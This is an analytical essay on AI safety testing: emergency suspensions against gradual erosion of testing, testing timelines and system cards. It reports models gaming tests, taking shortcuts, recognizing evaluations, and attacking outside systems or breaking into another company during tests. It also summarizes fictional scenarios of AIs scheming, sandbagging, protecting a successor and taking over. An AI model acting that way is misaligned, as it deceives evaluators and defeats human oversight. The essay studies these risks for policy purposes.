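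### When renewal turns a suspension into erosion

The main advantage of a suspension is that opponents can see it. A federal court ruled on the Gulf War regulation on January 31, 1991, six weeks after the FDA issued it. The challengers lost, but they could cite a published rule, a date and the official responsible. Nobody outside NASA could have done the same with the launch-constraint waivers issued before the *Challenger* accident.

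Renewal gradually removes this advantage. The first waiver attracts news coverage and argument about whether the crisis justifies it. By the fifth, the waiver is a routine agenda item, and the staff who handle it may never have worked under the full rule. They are likely to compare the new application with last year's waiver instead of the original rule.

A simple calculation shows how little protection an end date gives if renewals are easy. Suppose a waiver lasts one year and the authority approves each renewal with probability *r*. The expected length of the suspension, in years, is then

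1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If the authority grants half of all renewals, the suspension lasts two years on average. At 90 percent it lasts ten years, and at 95 percent twenty. The formula assumes that *r* stays constant. If each renewal makes the next one easier to approve, the average suspension is longer.

The best warning sign is probably that nobody is working to make the waiver unnecessary. A state that faces the same insect for a fourth year could have tested another treatment, and an AI company that waives outside testing for a fourth model could have hired more evaluators. A limit on the number of renewals, or a condition like the FDA's 1999 requirement to keep developing the drug, forces the applicant to do that work.

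### An emergency exception for AI testing

Release gates usually apply to the public launch, but companies often use a new model themselves first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could misuse such a model, thieves could steal it, or it could act against its developer's intentions. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (November 2026) proposes a fixed waiting period for safety testing before internal use.

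The proposal applies to checkpoints, the versions of a model that a company saves during training. The company sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the checkpoint's exact contents. For the next *X* days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. *X* would start at 10 and could rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents. Wang decided against blocking training as well, partly because that would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

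Under the one emergency exception, the auditor may let the company use a single named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a model that is already causing damage when its developer has just trained a corrected version that could counter it. A standards or legislative body then confirms or revokes the permission.

The scope is the strongest of the six parts. Any further training changes the hash, so a company could not quietly extend the permission to a newer version. But the hash doesn't show how the model is used, so the auditor would need activity logs to find out whether an engineer had used the emergency model for ordinary work between attacks. Problems with similar records undermined the Gulf War waivers.

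The trigger is narrower than "combat or the immediate threat of combat", since it requires a specific incident. A rival's product launch would not qualify on any natural reading. Somebody would still have to define what evidence counts, a gap that Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* also finds in recent proposals for emergency powers to shut AI systems down. The FDA's condition that no satisfactory alternative exists would help, because the company would have to show that its older, tested models could not do the job, which might often be hard. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) assumes that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one that is waiting. The paper uses this assumption to argue that waiting periods slow AI progress less than supporters hope, but the assumption also weakens most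 claims that a company cannot wait.

Authority is divided between the auditor and a public body, as it was between the Defense Department and FDA. Auditors would have to record refusals where other auditors can see them, so that a company refused by one cannot try another. The public body must also act quickly. If it took ten days to review an exception to a ten-day wait, the wait would be over before it could revoke the exception.

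For the same reason, the exception has a natural end date. It lets the company use a checkpoint at most *X* days early, after which the company may use that checkpoint anyway. However, a company could in effect renew the exception by requesting another for its next checkpoint. During a long series of attacks, it might do this every week, each time with a newly corrected version. No permission would last longer than ten days, but the company might never use a model that had completed its tests.

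The safety tests could serve as the substitute check if they continued while the model worked on the incident and the auditor received the results each day. This would take planning, since the people who know the model best would probably also be working on the incident. The waiting period runs in calendar days, so it could expire even if the testers had spent it on something else. Revoking the permission stops further use but does not remove the code the model has already written. Someone would have to review that code, just as the FDA wanted follow-up on soldiers who had already taken the drugs.

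### Why a company may not need an emergency

The Defense Department wrote to FDA in 1990 because the consent requirement was federal law and only FDA could make the exception. An AI company that wrote its own testing rule can change it without outside permission, so it has little reason to declare a crisis.

Anthropic, for example, has committed itself to waiting 14 days before using a new model in its own AI research, and its chief executive has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days, as Gould and Bostock report. Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and hopes to formalize them over time. If 14 days became inconvenient, Anthropic could publish a new version of the commitment that reduced the wait to seven. Some companies could adjust their safeguards without rewriting their frameworks, which already allow this if a rival moves first.

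Reputation gives a company some reason to keep its testing rule. Amodei argues that job candidates choose employers partly for their safety practices, and that rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. If so, a company that loosened its rule without a good reason would hurt its hiring, and claiming an emergency could reduce the harm by making the change look temporary and forced. The company would still choose the trigger, scope and end date itself. A waiting period fixed by law would take that choice away, giving companies much more reason to ask for emergency exceptions.

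## The two patterns in AI catastrophe scenarios, and which does more damage

A company that writes its own testing rules rarely needs to declare an emergency, but a single emergency exception could still do more harm than years of small cuts to testing. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to compare the two, so the evidence consists of a few published scenarios, in which researchers imagined how AI development might go wrong, and some simple arithmetic.

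### Scenarios in which testing fails gradually

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tells a story in which companies keep testing until the end. Early AI systems give customers false or dangerous advice, so companies train them to stop, and the problem becomes rarer. Later systems fake research data and steal money. The companies respond the same way and again see fewer incidents, but this time the systems have mainly learned to avoid getting caught.

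A manager in the story uses a chart showing fewer incidents to argue for building a bigger model. A worried colleague replies that more cunning systems would produce the same chart, and asks for evidence that the risk is low. The manager says that a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. People have this argument at many companies over several years, and the worried side keeps losing.

The companies in this story may never cut their testing. Their tests become less informative as the systems improve, so an auditor who compared this year's testing time with the original standard would find nothing wrong. The story also includes many decisions made under competitive pressure, but no single one settles the outcome. Karnofsky did not intend the story as a forecast. In *Success without dignity*, he gives humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety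 hardly grows.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, has two parts. In the first, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure. Police forces, for example, use them to reduce complaints, which the systems eventually do by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

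The second part ends suddenly. Some systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that increases their influence. They stop behaving well once society could no longer recover if many of them failed together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The crisis exposes a failure that was already there and doesn't lead anyone to suspend safety tests. Christiano adds that a society that fixes every small failure promptly may never get a medium-sized warning.

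In the comments on the post, Christiano said he wanted to describe failure under "business as usual", and that war and very fast progress would make it worse. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the gradual stage would last. He expected that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, and that people who had lost that ability would go on to lose nearly all control.

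### Scenarios that turn on a decision

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends much more on one decision. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. Testers find that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

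The two endings share the same history up to the committee's vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to protect Agent-4. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

However, the committee does not suspend a test, because the scenario has no release gate for internal use. Much of the outside checking had also failed earlier. OpenBrain gave outside evaluators a smaller public model only a week before its release. It had promised Britain's AI institute access before "deployment" but counted only external deployment, so the institute never saw the models OpenBrain used internally. After the vote, the committee again relies on past success, trusting the successor partly because "nothing bad has happened since".

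A crisis can also make people more careful. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 follow-up from AI Futures Project, companies release new agents although some executives want more time to fix them. One agent deletes a rarely used safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Its developer withdraws it and raises the share of computing power spent on safety from 4 to 9 percent. Congress orders companies to submit their models for government evaluation. Months later the president has Agent-4 shut down, even though this could cost the United States its lead over China. The order comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself.

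Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, imagines a crisis that makes release rules stricter but oversight weaker. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. Companies and security agencies keep using them, but far fewer outsiders can notice when the models fail. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be "death by 1,000 cuts" rather than a single event.

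None of these five scenarios contains an emergency suspension in the strict sense, and steady cuts in testing effort are almost as rare. More often, the tests mislead people, or people continue despite a warning. The scenarios therefore suggest how each pattern might contribute to a disaster, but they provide little evidence about which would do more damage.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a company releases ten models, each with a 10 percent chance of having a serious flaw before testing. Let *E* be the testing effort as a share of full effort, and let the probability that testing misses a flaw be 10^(−*E*). Full testing then misses 10 percent of flaws, half the effort misses 32 percent, and no testing misses all of them.

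| Policy | Average number of flaws released | Chance of releasing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing for all ten models | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 10% |
| One untested model, nine fully tested | 0.1 + (9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.19 | 18% |
| Effort falls by 20 percent with each release | 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.16 + 0.23 + … + 0.73) = 0.42 | 35% |

Gradual erosion does more than twice as much damage here as one emergency suspension. The first cut is almost harmless, since it raises the average by only 0.006 flaws. But by the tenth release the company is testing at 13 percent of full effort and missing 73 percent of flaws. To do more harm, the company would have to skip testing entirely on four of the ten releases while fully testing the other six.

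The company would probably not learn about the erosion from its own record. After five releases, the chance that no flaw has got through is 89 percent, compared with 95 percent under full testing. After all ten, it is still 65 percent.

The result depends heavily on how much testing the company gives up. Over ten releases, the erosion removes as much testing as 5.5 full evaluations, while the suspension removes one. If the company instead spread the loss of one evaluation evenly, by testing every model at 90 percent effort, it would add only 0.026 flaws, compared with 0.09 for the suspension. Losing the same amount of testing all at once is worse because, in the formula, the first hours of testing find the most flaws.

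The damage from erosion also depends on how fast it happens and how long it lasts. If the company cut its effort by a little under 7 percent per release, the damage over ten releases would equal that of one suspension. At 20 percent per release, the total damage first exceeds that of one suspension with the sixth model. A company that restored full testing after five releases would release 0.17 flaws on average, slightly fewer than the company that skipped one test.

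### Changing the assumptions

**A more dangerous crisis release.** A company in a crisis may want to rush out its most capable model, which could be much more likely to have a serious flaw. Suspending testing would do as much damage as gradual erosion if the untested model had about a 33 percent chance of a serious flaw. At 50 percent, the company that suspended testing would release 0.59 serious flaws on average.

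In that comparison, only the company in a crisis releases the dangerous model. If the company with eroded tests also has to release it, the break-even chance of a flaw depends on when the model comes. The chance is 36 percent if the model comes first, when both companies would normally test in full, 48 percent if it comes fifth, and 98 percent if it comes tenth. The last figure is so high because by then the eroded test finds so little that skipping it would hardly matter.

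**Inherited flaws.** A flaw may pass from one model to the next, especially if the older model helps to build the newer one. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 deliberately passes its flaw on to its successor. There are faint signs that a real model could try this. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that a model in training sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behavior of future models.

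Inheritance can be included by counting a flaw once for every model that carries it. If later tests can never find an inherited flaw, the timing of the suspension matters a lot. Skipping the test on the first of ten models gives an average count of 1.45, close to the 1.72 from erosion, while skipping it on the last gives only 0.64.

The result is very different if each new test has a fresh chance to find old flaws and the company removes every flaw it finds. A company that skips one test usually catches the flaw at the next release, and its average is about 0.21 whichever test it skips. Under erosion the average is 0.77, because each new test is weaker than the ones that already missed the inherited flaws.

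EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* suggests why later tests might fail to catch up. People increasingly depend on AI systems to help oversee other AI systems. If people fall too far behind, they can no longer trust the systems they need to recover, and the loss of control becomes stable. One bad release could then have lasting effects even if the company restored its full tests the next day.

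**Harm that cannot be undone.** If a single flaw could cause a permanent disaster, the chance of releasing any flaw matters more than the average number released. Erosion still looks worse by this measure, at 35 percent against 18 percent for suspension. Permanent harm also removes the chance to learn from a failure, though in the example such learning helps only a little. If the company restored full testing as soon as one flaw had done visible damage, its average would fall only from 0.42 to 0.36, since most of the risk comes before the first flaw gets through.

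### When a model behaves well only in tests

The formula assumes that more effort finds more flaws. It would not hold for a model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who appeared unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. He also describes a King Lear problem, after the king whose daughters were loving while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, but not after he gave up his power. An AI could similarly behave well as long as people can shut it down.

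If half of all serious flaws were of this kind, and no amount of ordinary testing could find them, ten fully tested releases would let through 0.55 flaws on average, compared with 0.60 with one suspension and 0.71 with erosion. Testing would be much less useful under every policy, so the choice between the patterns would matter less. If all serious flaws were of this kind, all three averages would be 1.0.

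A clean result also means less. A model with a 10 percent chance of a flaw has about a 1 percent chance after passing a full test that works as intended. If half of the possible flaws can escape detection, the chance after a pass is about 6 percent. If the test is run at 13 percent effort, the chance after a pass is 7.5 percent even when no type of flaw can escape detection in a full test. A company with full but misleading tests and a company with sound but badly eroded ones could therefore publish equally clean records, and both would be weak evidence.

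Repeating the tests does not solve this. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use. A model that always behaves well in tests and always badly in use has the same average across the two settings as one that behaves well half the time in both. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, which is under the limit of 10 percent, but if testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 percent.

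Current models can often tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The experiment did not measure whether models act differently when they recognize a test.

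The evidence on behavior is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and its author calls it tentative.

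Anthropic looked for the same effect inside its models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema criticizes the card for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

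OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. This suggests that a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

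*SayDo* (2026), a robotics benchmark, gives mixed evidence on whether a model acts more safely when it suspects a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others, but suspicion did not affect outcomes systematically. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer, decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

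None of these results shows a model hiding a long-term plan. Barak argues that current models mostly fail in ways related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction, rather than by secretly pursuing unrelated goals. If so, the share of flaws that can escape testing is probably still small, and ordinary testing remains valuable. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

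Companies can respond by changing the kind of test as well as its length. They can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, or examine its internal activity. A rule that requires only a fixed number of testing days would not make them do either.

### The case for worrying more about each pattern

One reason to worry more about gradual erosion is that it can last longer. Even an unwise suspension affects only one release if it ends, while erosion affects every release until somebody notices. Each cut to testing also makes the next test less likely to produce a warning.

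Erosion can also decide how a later crisis turns out. The committee in *AI 2027* voted under pressure, but it was also short of evidence. The tests given to Agent-4 were shorter and simpler than its ordinary work, so it could recognize them and behave well. Better tests might have given the committee proof instead of suspicious signs, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. An organization with strong tests at least knows what evidence it would be overriding if it went ahead.

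One reason to worry more about suspension is that erosion may not have time to cause its full damage. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from Agent-3 to Agent-5 in about eight months. If only four releases remain before a model can cause permanent harm, cuts of 20 percent per release add 0.04 flaws in the worked example, less than half of what one untested release adds. Another reason is that a company feels the most pressure to skip its tests when a new model could win a race or stop an attack, and that model is probably the most capable it has ever built.

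Erosion is a greater risk than a single exception if a company expects many more releases before its models become that dangerous, but not if it expects only a few. The company may not know how many releases remain, because it relies on the same tests to find out how dangerous its models have become.

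## How long AI models are tested and what companies publish

System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes state how long an outside tester had a model before launch. The reported periods fell sharply after GPT-4 in 2023 and have shown no steady trend since. In 2026, however, several evaluators reported that they had too little time to finish their work.

### From months to days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now had only days. METR had about three weeks to test o3, which OpenAI released that month.

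These figures do not all measure the same thing. Outside experts began trying to break early versions of GPT-4o in March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch. A critic could therefore cite a source for one week of testing, while a defender of OpenAI could cite one for ten weeks.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The table gives the main entries for outside evaluators, plus one for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

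| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Britain's AI Security Institute | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
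| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These testing times look quite different from Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals, which only got longer. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks and then fell to two. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but its American counterpart had about a week with each. The last two rows come from evaluators that appear only once, so they can't show a trend.

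The European Union's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, and most of the periods in the table are shorter. Only GPT-5's came close. METR had access to the model for four weeks before launch and spent three of them on the evaluation.

The list includes only models for which someone disclosed the length of the testing period. Google has one entry, "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. If a company never states how long its testers had, the list can't show whether it has cut their time.

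### What evaluators could not finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and fast access for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Because of this suspicion and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe.

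Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra but could not complete its study of whether the model can evade monitoring while working as an agent. In a separate test, the institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the network was fake, and the institute was still studying whether this suspicion explained the attacks when OpenAI published the card.

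Lack of time was also part of the reason Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first version 12 days before the launch but expected the experiments it needed to take much longer to develop.

The British institute's experts needed six hours of work on GPT-5.5 to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A count of testing days would include the work that found the jailbreak but would not show that the institute never tested the fix.

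Evaluators can also get much less than a day of testing from a day of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that they often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Some told Axios that they now get days of access instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

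Some evaluators have gained deeper access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. Apollo did not get GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

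### Late, missing and very long reports

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's term for a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published one a week later. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meager, and Fortune noted similar criticism of Meta's card for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on August 20, about six weeks after the model's launch, though xAI may have posted an earlier version.

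Google may have run every test its spokesperson mentioned, since a late report does not prove that a company skipped a test. But outsiders could not check this while people were already using the model.

By 2026 some system cards had become very long. hugobowne, in *Overview*, puts Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview at 244 pages. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, also released in June, lists tests of dangerous capabilities on pages 33 to 65 in its table of contents. The British institute's findings on alignment and on monitoring take up about a page each, but these page counts don't show how long the institute's work took.

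A model card's length is a poor measure of testing for other reasons too. Anthropic's cards also cover the welfare of its models, and the card for Mythos Preview describes about 20 hours of sessions with a clinical psychiatrist. OpenAI lengthened the Astra card twice in September by adding appendices on other products. Samadi points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Google divided its safety claims for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. Counting only the model card would underestimate what Google published.

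A system card is better judged by whether it includes the facts an outsider would need, such as which version each evaluator tested, for how long, and what the evaluator could not do. The Astra card does fairly well. OpenAI printed Apollo's complaint about time and later added a warning that a test with no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, complained that Google did not even name the outside testers of Gemini 3. The best evidence of short testing therefore comes from the companies that disclose the most, and a ranking based on that evidence would place them lower because they disclosed it.

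### Tests that reveal less

Testing can also get weaker while the hours stay the same, because a test that was informative about one model may provide little information about a stronger one.

One cause is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them. Until about 2025, companies could cite low scores to argue that a model was safe to release because it could not do anything very dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly companies lost this evidence. Researchers published LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79 percent.

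Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI has retired two older hacking benchmarks because models were scoring at or near the maximum. The amount of testing did not fall, since OpenAI added newer benchmarks and had its own experts supervise Astra's attempts to break into a real browser and operating system.

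Scores can be hard to interpret even on tests that models have not saturated. Astra scored 63 percent on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent, but it refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. METR had a similar problem measuring how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, because the model kept taking shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

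Companies also rely more on judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI replaced two of its tests for the most serious biological dangers with three new ones based on unpublished experiments. It set the warning levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. In one test, where the model predicts how mutations change a protein, the warning level is 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. If a later model scores 0.62, OpenAI could conclude either that the model is dangerous or that 0.60 was too low.

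Anthropic described its biology decision for Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and it held the same judgment about Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and Anthropic then decides whether they are high enough. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good but objects to one about automated research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

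Safety testing can erode gradually more easily when a company has not committed to a number in writing, but relying on judgment can also make a company stricter. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The third problem is that models can recognize tests. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that, during a test for political flattery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators it thought they were testing it. Six months later, Anthropic found internal signs in about 29 percent of transcripts that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The 43 percent that cheema cites for Mythos 5.2 is not directly comparable because it excludes cases where the awareness had no visible effect.

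More time would have let the British institute check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, but it would not make a saturated benchmark informative or settle how METR should count shortcuts. Testing also takes longer when a model suspects a test, because evaluators have to design more realistic experiments, which Apollo lacked the time to do for Opus 4.6. A fixed week with every model may therefore become less adequate over time.

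### Use inside the company before testing ends

All these periods end at the public launch, but a company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026, and published the system card in April.

Before that internal release, Anthropic held the model back from agentic tools for 24 hours while a team tested its alignment. hugobowne notes in *Section 1* that this was the company's first such review. The team ran about a dozen light checks at once. In one, it replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers to see how the model would respond. In another, it looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

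A day is very little time to examine a new model. Anthropic later committed to a 14-day wait, which is much stricter, so by this measure testing has grown.

OpenAI made a similar change after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was restricted at first. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards.

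Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in September that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan also doubted whether published tests represent how companies use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models were running without some of their usual safeguards when they broke into other companies' systems during tests.

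Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, an extra week of testing before launch may come too late, and outside evaluators need access much earlier. Testing could also cause harm, so a longer test would be safer only if the company could contain the model during the test.

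### Evidence that testing has grown

Automated tests now do far more in a day than human testers could in 2023. Apollo had Astra for three days and completed at least 30,000 runs of one task, including control runs. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave as a coding assistant for its own staff. It took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra generate that step while another model imitated the computer's responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from real work, Astra identified only about 10 percent of them as possible tests.

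For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its testing of safeguards as "more intensive than for any earlier release". It used over 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on one processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Automation does not fully replace expert attention. An outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to CodingFleet. The British institute made progress toward one in a short period of testing.

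More organizations also take part in testing. At least five outside groups tested Astra: Apollo, the British institute, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving attacks on real software and hardware, and the model solved 86.

Tests are also shorter because some releases are smaller advances. OpenAI published a separate card in August 2026 for a modest update to GPT-5.6. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July after finding that it was worse at hacking than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already tested. Five weeks of testing for such a model might be wasteful.

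But small steps add up. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. If it compared each version only with the one before, it could conclude three times that little had changed, even if the total change was large. Mowshowitz worries about this with the biology tests for Mythos 5.2, writing that "the frog continues to boil". He thinks it unlikely that this version crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that the tests will give warning of the one that does.

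### What a fair measure would need

A fair measure would compare the effort spent testing a model with its gain in capability over the last fully tested model. Suppose evaluators spend two weeks on each of two releases. The first doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the second quadruples it. The second release then got half as much testing per doubling, even though evaluators spent the same amount of time on both.

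The public data are not good enough to calculate the amount of testing per doubling of capability. OpenAI disclosed its processor-hours for one kind of test on one model, but companies do not regularly publish the hours their staff and outside evaluators spend. Capability is also hard to measure. METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than four and a half doublings, so the testing per doubling could look either generous or very limited, depending on which figure is used.

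Companies could supply much of the missing information by listing each evaluator's dates of access, the version tested, the hours worked, the usage limits and any unfinished tests in their system cards. Comparing the same evaluator's figures across several models would avoid most of the confusion over what counts as testing time.

Until then, the most useful evidence is probably what evaluators write about their own work. For Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Astra, at least one outside evaluator either could not run a test it considered necessary or could not draw a firm conclusion from the tests it ran. Reports like these are better evidence of inadequate testing than a small number of testing days, because they reflect how difficult the model was to test. They probably understate the problem, since evaluators depend on the companies for access and sometimes need their approval to publish.

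## Changes to AI companies' safety rules, and releases they stopped

A company can weaken its safety testing by changing what it must do after a bad result, even if it doesn't shorten any tests. Between 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publicly revised their safety frameworks, loosening some promises and adding others. From August to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted training runs and releases because of safety concerns.

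### Telling learning from normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test based on the timing of such changes. Changes should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events if its standards are slipping. They also predict how the wording will change. Slipping standards should produce more permissive procedures and firmer provisions for responding to rivals, while learning should lead a company to qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. They leave the test itself to future research.

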